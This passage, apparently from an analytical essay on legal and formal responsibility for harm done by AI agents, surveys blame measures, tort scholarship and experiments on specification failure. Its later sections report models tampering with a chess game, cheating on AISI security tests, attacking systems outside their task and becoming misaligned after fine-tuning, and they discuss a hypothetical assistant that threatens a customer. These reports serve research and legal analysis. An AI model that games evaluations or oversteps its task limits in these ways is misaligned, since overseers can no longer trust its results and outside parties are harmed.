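The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the **degree of blame**, is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she believed before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

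Suppose the skipped test matters only in a harmful setting, in which the agent can reach client records and the deployer and user both make their mistakes. There the developer's responsibility would be 1, and elsewhere it would be 0. If the developer thought the harmful setting 5% likely, its degree of blame is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

Suppose, though, that nobody at the developer read customer reports that would have led a careful reader to put the chance at 40%. The developer's blame is then 0.40, based on what it should have believed. If any one of the faults was enough in that setting, this redundancy would again reduce the blame, to 0.40 × 1/3, or about 0.13.

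Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Judged by the doctor's actual beliefs when he gave the drug, his degree of blame is 0. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer will argue that the court should use the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Blame can also be judged by what he believes after the death, which usually makes it higher. They note that different legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs.

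Measuring blame by beliefs held after the event is useful when nobody can tell which harms a decision caused. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbour catches a cold, and there is a one in three chance that he would have escaped it without the spray. The farmer's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, and his share of the cold's $300 cost is $100. A developer whose shortcut made a common error somewhat more common could be in the same position.

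### Links that may not hold

When the developer skips the test, the later faults have not happened yet. Suppose three more things must go wrong before the client loses anything: the deployer removes the filter, the user walks away, and the agent chooses to delete the records. If each happens half the time, independently of the others, the chance of harm is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Skipping the test raised the risk of harm from zero to 12.5%. If the harm occurs, the skipped test is still a but-for cause of it, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

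In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) measure blameworthiness as the probability of harm given what the person did, minus the probability given what she could have done instead. They reduce the result if the alternative required a sacrifice, because people do not usually blame a man for failing to give up his life to save someone else's. The developer's blameworthiness is 0.125 before any reduction for the burden of running the test. It is 0.5 for a user who walks away knowing about the skipped test and the missing filter, since only the agent's choice remains uncertain.

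Being early in the chain does seem to help the developer here, but that is because the links are uncertain. A chain of twenty links that each hold 99% of the time has an 82% chance of ending in harm, compared with 12.5% for three links that each hold half the time. A developer also starts many chains at once. If twenty customers each run an independent 12.5% risk of losing records, the chance that at least one of them does is about 93%. The company that started all twenty chains may therefore be taking a larger risk than the person at the far end of one.

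The measure can assign little blame to each member of a group when they all expect the others to act badly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a fishing community in which each fisherman rightly expects the rest to overfish. Each has low blameworthiness because his own restraint would change little, although together they could easily have saved the stock. A developer that is sure its customers will be careless could make a similar excuse if their carelessness would be enough to cause the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the result "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest assessing the group as if it were one person, then using Chockler and Halpern's measures to divide the blame, but they leave the details to further research.

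They do accept the excuse that the outcome would have happened anyway, provided this was certain. If an army was bound to install a candidate whatever the voters did, someone who voted for him is not blameworthy for his victory. They add that such certainty is rare. A company that says a competitor would have released the same agent would have to show how likely that was, and its blameworthiness would fall only by that much.

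They define intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it. The company that trained the invoice assistant would have released it even if the release had no effect on the florist's credit record, so the company did not intend to damage the record. A user who used the assistant in order to ruin the florist would have intended the damage, however many layers separated the user from it.

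### Unusual circumstances

Courts and ordinary speakers often treat remote causes as weaker. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, accept that causation can fade along a chain but deny that the number of links explains it. In their example, based on an 1877 Irish case, a match sets fire to a cask of rum aboard a ship, the ship burns, the insurer loses heavily and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The match leads to his death only because there was rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, a policy with that insurer and an unstable executive. The insurer's loss leads to it given only the last of these conditions. They therefore predict that people will more readily call the loss a cause of his death than the match.

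For software, the strength of the causal connection therefore depends on what the developer could regard as normal. If deployers regularly remove filters and users regularly walk away, the circumstances linking a skipped test to lost records are unremarkable, and the connection weakens very little. Halpern and Hitchcock also report that the philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked them whether someone could avoid responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. His example was a homeowner who asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water the flowers. They suspect that the neighbour would be just as culpable, but that people might see her as less of a cause and blame the homeowner for choosing her. Similarly, people might see a deployer known for removing safeguards as less of a cause and blame the developer that supplied it.

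### Agents that react to one another

So far each person's fault has been independent of the others', but in practice a deployer may remove a filter because the developer assured it that the model was safe. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies such sequences, in which several agents act over time and each sees only part of the situation. It discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because he has seen the antidote go in. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the antidote a cause of the man's survival because the poison would have killed him without it, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. The paper proposes a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it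 chose.

They compared the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. In one version the players made twelve moves in total, and in most games at least two of these broke a condition that the new definition imposes. Correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% under one attribution method and up to 112% under another. These differences are large for a simple card game, and they come entirely from the choice of definition.

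Under the simple 1/(k + 1) rule, if a developer makes two mistakes and either alone would have caused the harm, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, so the second mistake makes the first look less important. Under the methods that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, an agent cannot reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. Their calculations are slow for long sequences, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a faster search for the causes.

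Engineers now use related ideas to find out why teams of language-model agents fail. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the agents, after finding that language models asked to judge a failure often confuse symptoms with causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a more direct experiment, which treats the run as a structural causal model, has the agent make one of its choices again, and measures how much the likely outcome changes. This suits language models because they may choose differently each time. However, the method was validated on artificial failures with known causes.

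Even with good experiments, someone has to decide which cause to name. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Correcting either step would have saved the task, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, here the invention. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. Applied to people, the first rule would tend to single out developers, and the second would single out whoever had the job of supervising. The causal structure is the same under both rules, and the disagreement is about duties.

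These methods also mostly cover steps within a single run. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) goes a little further by separating losses due to a financial agent's decisions from losses due to faults in the infrastructure around it. But a model whose variables are the agent's steps cannot identify a reward formula as the cause, because the formula is not one of its variables.

### Who chooses the variables and the beliefs

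The most serious objection to this approach is that two very similar models can disagree about whether one event caused another. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge this and regard it as a strength. Halpern argues that the dispute should be about which model is better, since lawyers already argue about which description of events is better. He is more wary in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), where he calls the choice of variables a powerful tool but "one that can be abused".

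Causal models would be easy to abuse. A developer's lawyer could treat the AI model's training as background, like the oxygen in a forest fire, and leave the user's absence as the only candidate cause. Degrees of responsibility are just as easy to manipulate. When any one of the three faults was enough to cause the harm, the user's degree was 1/3. If her lawyer persuades the court that the developer skipped two tests rather than one, and that either omission was enough, three other things must change before her absence matters, and her degree falls to 1/4 even though her own conduct is the same. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), by Halpern and Hitchcock, concludes that whoever builds a causal model must justify it, and that far more work is needed on what makes a model reasonable before anyone relies on one in practice.

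The measures also don't specify what a person ought to have believed, so the developer's blame was 0.05 or 0.40 depending on whose estimate went into the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their definition works with whatever probabilities seem most appropriate, and they would not use those of a drunk driver who thinks he is safe. Using the developer's actual beliefs would reward ignorance, because a company that runs no tests has little evidence that anything will go wrong. Using the beliefs it should have had avoids this, but someone must first decide how much testing and reading of customers' complaints was reasonable.

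## Legal scholarship on intent and foreseeability in learned behaviour

Lawyers work out what a person intended or should have foreseen by reading her emails, questioning her and her colleagues, and asking what a reasonable person would have done in her place. Legal scholars disagree about whether these methods still work when a trained model comes between the person and the harm.

### When nobody wrote the plan

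*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that legal tests for intent and causation often fail when applied to black-box AI. In its example, a designer gives a share-trading neural network access to share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and tells it to make a profit. It does, though the designer cannot tell how. It places many orders and withdraws some of them, and it often retweets news articles before and after it trades. One day the price of a share collapses within seconds, and the program makes money. Investors sue, accusing the designer of manipulating the market with phantom orders and spreading false statements. He answers that he asked only for profit and was surprised that the program used Twitter in that way.

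The investors must prove a guilty state of mind, and they have no proof of one. Bathaee contrasts their case with *United States v. Coscia*, then the only criminal conviction for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them once the price has moved. Coscia used an ordinary program with written rules, and its programmer testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy". Nobody could testify to that about the neural network, because nobody gave it such an instruction.

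Bathaee thinks causation tests fail as well. Proximate cause depends on what the creator or user could reasonably foresee, and he argues that they cannot foresee the effects of a system whose reasoning is opaque to them. He also rejects strict liability, because people cannot take precautions against something they cannot predict. He proposes a sliding scale instead. Courts should apply the usual tests when a person closely supervises the system, but make liability easier to prove when the system acts alone. In that second case, liability should depend on how transparent the system is, what limits people placed on it and how carefully they watched it.

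This argument is convincing for laws that require a purpose, but much less so for negligence. Bathaee himself says that failing to forbid spoofing would probably be negligent. Even without predicting the retweets, the designer could have questioned whether a trading program needed a Twitter account. The less he could predict about the program's strategy, the more reason he had to restrict what it could access.

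In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) doubts that even negligence law can deal with harm involving AI, at least where the AI advises a person who then decides. A doctor who discharges a patient on a program's advice is still subject to malpractice law. But the program is useful because it finds patterns she cannot see, so she often cannot tell a mistake from a good recommendation. Unforeseeable errors then become normal, and when that happens, Selbst writes, "negligence law ceases to function". He opposes making only manufacturers liable, because professionals could then escape their duty of care by buying a more advanced computer. He suggests that legislators may have to require, at a minimum, that AI be interpretable and transparent.

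Selbst describes the program's errors as statistical certainties embedded in the technology. Knowing the error rate does little to help a doctor with the patient in front of her, but it matters to the developer's decision to sell the program, just as a known failure rate matters to a brake maker's.

Agents add to the difficulty because the user no longer makes the final decision. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) define "fluid agency" as behaviour that is partly random, changes as the user interacts with the system, and adapts to new contexts. A user who asks a research agent for a report sets its purpose, but the agent decides which sources to trust and how to weigh them. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that human and machine contributions become "unmappable", meaning that nobody can reliably tell them apart in the result. In tort law, which covers compensation for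 wrongs such as negligence, they would stop trying to trace causes and use strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, also observes that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it, but thinks courts can tell different kinds of cases apart. When someone uses an agent purely as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings still apply. Yao separates these cases from those in which a person and an agent plan together and those in which the agent drifts from its task by itself. The invoice assistant looks most like a case of drift, since the bookkeeper planned nothing with it beyond her three words.

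Unmappability also seems a bigger problem for authorship than for harm. We can easily identify who gave the invoice assistant a browser, even though it may be impossible to tell whose idea a paragraph in a jointly written report was.

### Hilbert's five layers

Other scholars focus on the people who make the system. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead lawyers, and that the main difficulty is that causation is spread so widely among human contributors. Tschider points out in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people control every step of building an AI product, from selecting data to tuning the result, but finds that the law offers very few remedies when the product is unsafe.

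Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more optimistic about existing law. He is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, and has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. His article, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, starts from four American lawsuits. On his reading, the judges used different doctrines to reach the same result, that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do. He thinks a single principle explains all four.

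The principle comes from how machine learning works. No system can learn until someone has chosen an objective function. Hilbert checks this against each main type of learning, including "unsupervised" learning, in which nobody labels the data but a researcher still chooses what the system should optimise. People then make further choices at four more layers:

| Hilbert's layer | Who acts | What they choose | In the invoice case |
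|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and developer | What the system optimises | A reward for a shorter list of unpaid invoices |
| Training | Developer | Data, design and corrections | Practice tasks in which threats got invoices paid |
| Deployment | Deployer | Audience, system prompt and safeguards | A browser, and no approval step |
| Use | User | The request | "Reduce unpaid invoices" |
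| Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Whether anyone notices and withdraws the report |

Hilbert concludes that a system's output combines many people's intentions. They are not all equally at fault, because fault depends on how specific each person's intention was. In his example, someone who makes a one-sided die knows how it will land and so intends the result, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the roll. If a particular roll of the six-sided die does harm, its maker is at most reckless or negligent, depending on how foreseeable the harm was.

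In this comparison, a large language model is a die with an astronomical number of sides, which the developer weighted through its choice of data and training. The developer did not choose the words that any one user receives, but it chose the process that makes some words more likely than others, so it is accountable for those probabilities. Hilbert would ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available and whether the developer disclosed the kinds of harm it knew about. A clear warning can shift responsibility to the person who uses the model.

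A court would decide three issues for each person or company involved. The first is **attribution**, or whether the decision was theirs and how specific their intention was. The second is **causation**, or whether the decision contributed to the harm and whether that type of harm was foreseeable. The third is **apportionment**, or what share of the responsibility is theirs, although the court may make each party liable for the whole loss if nobody can separate the contributions.

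In the invoice case, the reward formula plainly came from the developer. It reflected no intention about florists, so the developer's fault depends on what its engineers knew or should have known. They could have foreseen that the assistant would press people who owed nothing, and a reward that counted only undisputed debts would have made this less likely. Hilbert would then ask the same questions about the deployer's browser and the bookkeeper's request. He warns against multiplying the layers' probabilities as if they were independent events, because each layer influences the ones after it.

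### Does choosing a goal mean intending what follows?

Hilbert supports his account with a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". But her remark is about means that a person takes, and the engineers who rewarded a shorter list did not take the credit agency as their means, because they never thought of it. If an engineer had seen the assistant threaten people during testing and had kept the formula because threats worked, the remark would apply to that engineer. Otherwise, choosing an objective does not mean intending its by-products.

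For the most part, Hilbert needs only a weaker claim. He says that liability requires only that someone's intentional decisions made this category of output a foreseeable risk. This is much easier to defend, but it relies on foreseeability, and intention only identifies whose decisions to examine. A careless driver intends to drive, but that does not make the crash intentional.

He also says that a system's unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal "deepens" the responsibility of whoever specified that goal. That seems right if people in the field know that such goals tend to produce such behaviour, but it is hard to see how surprise alone could make anyone more at fault.

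His list of layers also omits the model's own choice of means. He goes straight from the user's request to the duty to watch for harm, and treats what happens in between as if it carried out everyone's intentions. But nobody intended the model to report the florist. People created the conditions in which it did so, which is a good reason to examine their conduct, but doesn't show that they collectively intended the report.

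Hilbert maintains that "the chain is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". He says it would break only if a system replaced its own objective with goals that did not derive from any human input, which no existing system can do. This is plausible as a claim about causes, and the formal models support it.

Fault is different because it can be missing even when every link in the chain is present. If the developer, the deployer and the bookkeeper all took proper care, and the assistant still harmed the florist in a way none of them had reason to expect, nobody would have been even negligent. She would be in the position Matthias described, and calling the chain "attenuated" would not help her. Hilbert does put strict liability at the bottom of his scale for civil cases, but that would only compensate her, without showing that anyone was at fault.

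In practice, severe attenuation and a responsibility gap are therefore the same thing. Hilbert's account is more useful in the many cases of mild attenuation, because under it a court has to look for carelessness at every layer before concluding there was none.

He concedes that four gaps remain in the institutions that would have to apply his principle:

- **Many companies.** When several firms contribute to one system, their shares are hard to prove. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, where each polluter is liable and must itself show that its share was smaller, or from the common insurance fund for nuclear operators.
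- **Proof.** An injured person can rarely show which design choice led to which output. Courts could presume a defect when the harm belongs to a foreseeable category, and let the company prove that it took adequate care.
- **Changes after release.** Product liability law looks at the product as sold, but a deployer may later remove its safeguards. It remains unclear who has to keep watching for harm.
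- **Delay.** Lawsuits take years. Hilbert would like a specialised agency that could require authorisation before companies release the riskiest systems.

The gap in proof is close to Bathaee's original complaint. Hilbert is probably right that it is a problem of evidence rather than concepts, but the injured person loses either way until a court or legislature shifts the burden of proof.

### How broadly to describe the harm

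Bathaee and Hilbert reach opposite conclusions about foreseeability largely because they describe the harm differently. Bathaee asks whether the designer could have foreseen what his program did, while Hilbert asks whether anyone could have foreseen that kind of harm.

One of Hilbert's examples is the attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score well on a security test. Someone at OpenAI might have considered any of these predictions beforehand:

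1. These agents will break into Hugging Face this July.
2. Agents with their safeguards switched off, and a hacking test to pass, may attack computers outside the test.
3. Some agent will exceed its task.
4. Something will go wrong.

Whether a harm seems foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. A defendant's lawyer will choose a description so detailed that nobody could have predicted it with any confidence, and the injured party's lawyer will choose one so general that anybody could have. The old complaint that everything and nothing is foreseeable applies more strongly to AI agents, because the details of what they do are so often new.

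Hilbert's dice show how much the description matters. In one example, harm follows if the same number comes up five times in a row, and he gives the chance as 0.01%. That is roughly correct for one particular number, such as five sixes:

(1/6)⁵ ≈ 0.013%

But he says that it makes no difference which number comes up, and there are six of them:

6 × (1/6)⁵ ≈ 0.077%

Describing the harm more broadly makes it six times as likely for each customer. If a thousand customers each roll a die five times, the chance that at least one of them gets five sixes is about 12%, and the chance that at least one gets the same number five times is about 54%. The maker sold the same dice in both cases. It would have almost no chance of predicting which customer would roll which number five times, but the chance that some customer would do so is close to even.

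Hilbert applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. OpenAI can therefore expect to serve a large group of vulnerable people, although the figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill.

The law already has a sensible guide to how broadly a foreseeable harm should be described. Bathaee quotes the legal scholar Dan Dobbs, who treated foreseeability as shorthand for harm of a kind that the defendant should have avoided by acting more carefully. On this view, a useful description would have helped somebody choose a precaution. "Something will go wrong" is too vague to suggest any precaution, while "These agents will attack Hugging Face" suggests one that is far too narrow. A warning that agents may attack computers outside the test gives an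 engineer good reason to cut the test off from the internet and check that she has succeeded.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) shows that American courts do not apply a single standard of breadth to foreseeability. Foreseeability comes up three times in a negligence case. The judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. The jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding whether the harm was too remote.

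When deciding whether someone was careless, most courts describe the foreseeable harm broadly. Abungu repeats an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. When deciding whether the harm was too remote, courts pay more attention to the particular injury, and an unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim. The approach to duty varies by state. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from this stage, while New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. A judge who requires a detailed prediction of the harm at this stage can dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

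Abungu would therefore change only how courts decide whether a duty exists. In Abungu's view, they should accept in general that autonomous agents may injure people through "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse", and leave the details to the jury. The change is modest because a developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful or that the accident was highly unusual. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch also favour broad descriptions, though Weil would apply them to remoteness.

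Abungu favours the injured person because opacity and autonomy result from developers' own "abstraction choices". Engineers who design a coffee machine specify that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Similarly, developers specify a reward and leave the rest to training, because this makes their models more accurate. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use unpredictability as a defence when they accepted it for better performance. Nor can they defend themselves by showing that the whole industry does the same, since courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

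The argument works better for autonomy than for opacity. Abungu lists decision trees and rule-based systems among the more transparent alternatives, but nobody can use a decision tree to build an assistant that writes letters and browses the web. Developers must often choose between an opaque model and no product. Autonomy is easier to adjust. The invoice assistant, for example, could have done nearly all its work while asking permission before it contacted anyone outside the firm.

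Critics may object that the category of misalignment, malfunction and misuse includes almost everything an agent could do wrong. Abungu discusses a related objection by Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make anyone more careful. He replies that compensating people matters too, and that liability might lead companies to choose safer designs. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) suggests more practical questions for courts, such as whether unpredictable behaviour could do serious harm in this use, and whether a human could override it. A company can answer both before release without predicting anything specific.

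None of this would help the florist much, because she lost a loan and Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Reporting an honest customer as a defaulter might qualify.

### Using the system's own predictions

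However broadly a court describes the harm, it still needs evidence of what the developer should have known. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts look for this evidence in the AI system itself, using the goals it pursued as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide the blame among the people and companies. Mukherjee and Chang call the approach a legal fiction that lets a court examine the human choices behind the system, and they do not want to make AI a legal person.

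In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user has a defence because the request was lawful and general, and the developer has one because it can say that it sells a general-purpose tool.

The system's predictions could weaken such defences. Suppose the invoice assistant had written, just before submitting the form, that a default report would probably frighten the florist into paying. The note would not prove that any engineer knew this, but it would suggest that the developer could have used its own product to predict the risk, and that the engineers might have discovered it by running the model on a few disputed invoices.

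Courts would need to use this evidence carefully. The assistant's prediction might depend on something the developer could not have known, such as the florist's failure to answer emails. A model's notes may also leave out what influenced its decision. If developers regularly lost cases because of such notes, some might train their models to write fewer.

Mukherjee and Chang call contributions unmappable in one article but propose a way to map them in the next. They present the second approach as the more conservative option, for courts that want to keep looking for fault. No-fault schemes would be simpler, but they give careful companies less of an advantage because liability doesn't depend on who was careless.

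The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards, because the systems have no intentions. In Bathaee's trading case, a court would ask whether placing and withdrawing those orders was acceptable market conduct, without having to find that anyone meant to deceive. This closes the loophole that worried Bathaee, but a program cannot pay damages, so the court must still decide which person or company was responsible for meeting the standard. Objective standards suit compensation better than serious crime, where the difference between an accident and a murder depends on what somebody meant to do.

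### When an agent commits a crime

A user who tells an AI agent to steal is still responsible for the theft, despite the layers of abstraction between his instruction and the act. Criminal law has long treated a person who commits a crime through an "innocent agent", someone unaware of the crime, as if he had committed it himself, and the same reasoning fits a machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers the harder case of a user who asks for something lawful and an agent that commits a crime to achieve it. The user did not want a crime, the developer did not expect one, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind.

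Krook describes a further layer of abstraction, since agents can now hire people. On a website called RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could use the same method to have one person collect a key, another drive a van and a third carry a box, without any of them knowing they were taking part in a burglary. Each of them would probably be innocent, and the user might be too.

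English courts can convict someone who only encourages a crime, if he intends to encourage it. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." A friend who said this intending to encourage him could have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not rule on the chatbot's culpability or focus on the liability of the company behind the app.

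Krook would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. He would also hold users and the people agents hire strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. He considers punishing the agents themselves but finds this impractical.

Strict liability is harsher in criminal law than in a claim for compensation, because it can give someone a criminal record for a risk she never thought about. The bookkeeper asked for something lawful and would have good reason to feel wronged if convicted. Recklessness seems a fairer standard for most of these cases. It requires awareness of the risk, so the bookkeeper would probably be innocent the first time her assistant broke the law. If she found out and let it carry on unsupervised, she would have much less of an excuse. A developer may have just as little excuse from its first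 sale, if its own tests had already shown the model breaking rules to finish a task.

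## Laboratory tests of how far trained models depart from what was specified

Experiments can partly answer whether a developer should have expected its model to break rules. Researchers who write the specification themselves know exactly what they asked for, and they can run the same test hundreds of times and count how often the model departs from it.

Two faults can lead to the same bad behaviour. In reward hacking, the specification is wrong, as with the invoice formula that gave full credit for frightening people into paying. In **goal misgeneralisation**, the specification is right, but the model learns a different goal that also fits every case in training.

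### The right reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play it, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, which matched what they wanted. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program often ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed it.

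Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same points throughout training, so the reward could not teach the program the difference. The game puts the coin at the right-hand end by default, so the researchers did not have to contrive this result. The more often Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the program ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to fetch them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method that led the program to the coin even after the coin had moved, with no further information about reward.

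A better formula might therefore not have saved the florist's loan. If the engineers had rewarded the assistant only for collecting undisputed debts, but had simulated no disputed accounts, the old and new formulas would have given identical scores in every training case. The assistant could have learned the same habit from either. The mistake would then be in the training data rather than the objective, and the same company chose both.

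Di Langosco and colleagues could easily fix CoinRun because they knew which two things had coincided. An assistant that writes to real businesses encounters far more coincidences than anyone could list, so varying the training cases helps mainly with the ones somebody has thought of.

### Winning by any route

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won honestly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted similar tampering in 36% of 123 runs.

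"Win" is an incomplete specification, although few people would think to add "by legal moves". The experiment shows how much choice of method an ordinary request leaves to the model. It is weaker evidence of how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly, because honest play always lost in this game.

Written rules do not remove the problem. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), describes how the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. AISI never prompted a model to cheat, and it counted a run as cheating only if the model left the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these two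 models, but it could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, and the model kept trying until its attempts to reach outside services set off a security alarm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway. The model's text included the rule in those cases, so a vague specification cannot be the whole explanation. AISI thinks the cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is.

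### Bad code and bad advice

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment from early 2025 in which Jan Betley and colleagues found a departure much stranger than cheating at chess. The researchers fine-tuned large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training the finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request with code containing a security weakness, and nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

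The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. One told a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. On a selection of questions, 20% of the models' answers were clearly harmful or hostile, compared with almost none from an ordinary GPT-4o. On a larger set, the figure was 5.9%. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding", and researchers now call the effect **emergent misalignment**.

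*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison groups that Betley and colleagues also trained. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the user in its examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which depended on whether the user in the examples had wanted such code.

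Other training data can have a stronger effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. But the effect is fragile. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only two, both very large, showed it consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor features of the data, such as the length of the responses, strongly affected how quickly further training appeared to remove the misalignment.

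Part of the effect may have little to do with harmful content in the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of this kind of research, trained models on harmless but odd tastes and still found that 5.9% of coherent responses were misaligned with one dataset and 4.5% with another. Betley and colleagues found a similar rate, 5.9%, for insecure code on their larger set of questions, although the models and questions differed. Searching the training data for malicious examples is therefore not enough to prevent the problem.

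### What experts expected

Soligo and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey, meaning one whose plan the organisers recorded in advance. The survey is unusually direct evidence about foreseeability, because a court normally has to ask witnesses, long after everyone has learned what happened, what they would have expected.

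If specialists did not foresee the result, it would be hard to call an ordinary developer careless for missing it. But the survey supports only a narrow excuse. A company that trained a model on insecure code and sold it could still have foreseen that its customers would receive insecure code. The excuse also lasted only until February 2025, when Betley and colleagues published their results and any developer could read about them.

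By August 2026, researchers could predict where harmful answers would appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each prompt was to the average of the training examples. They then trained the model and scored its answers. The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more harmful the answers tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose.

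The figure is slightly inflated because Li and colleagues reported the result from each network's best-performing layer. They also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so their measure is better at identifying dangerous kinds of question than at predicting a particular answer. Even so, the experts' surprise seems to have reflected what was known in early 2025 more than anything permanently mysterious about learning systems.

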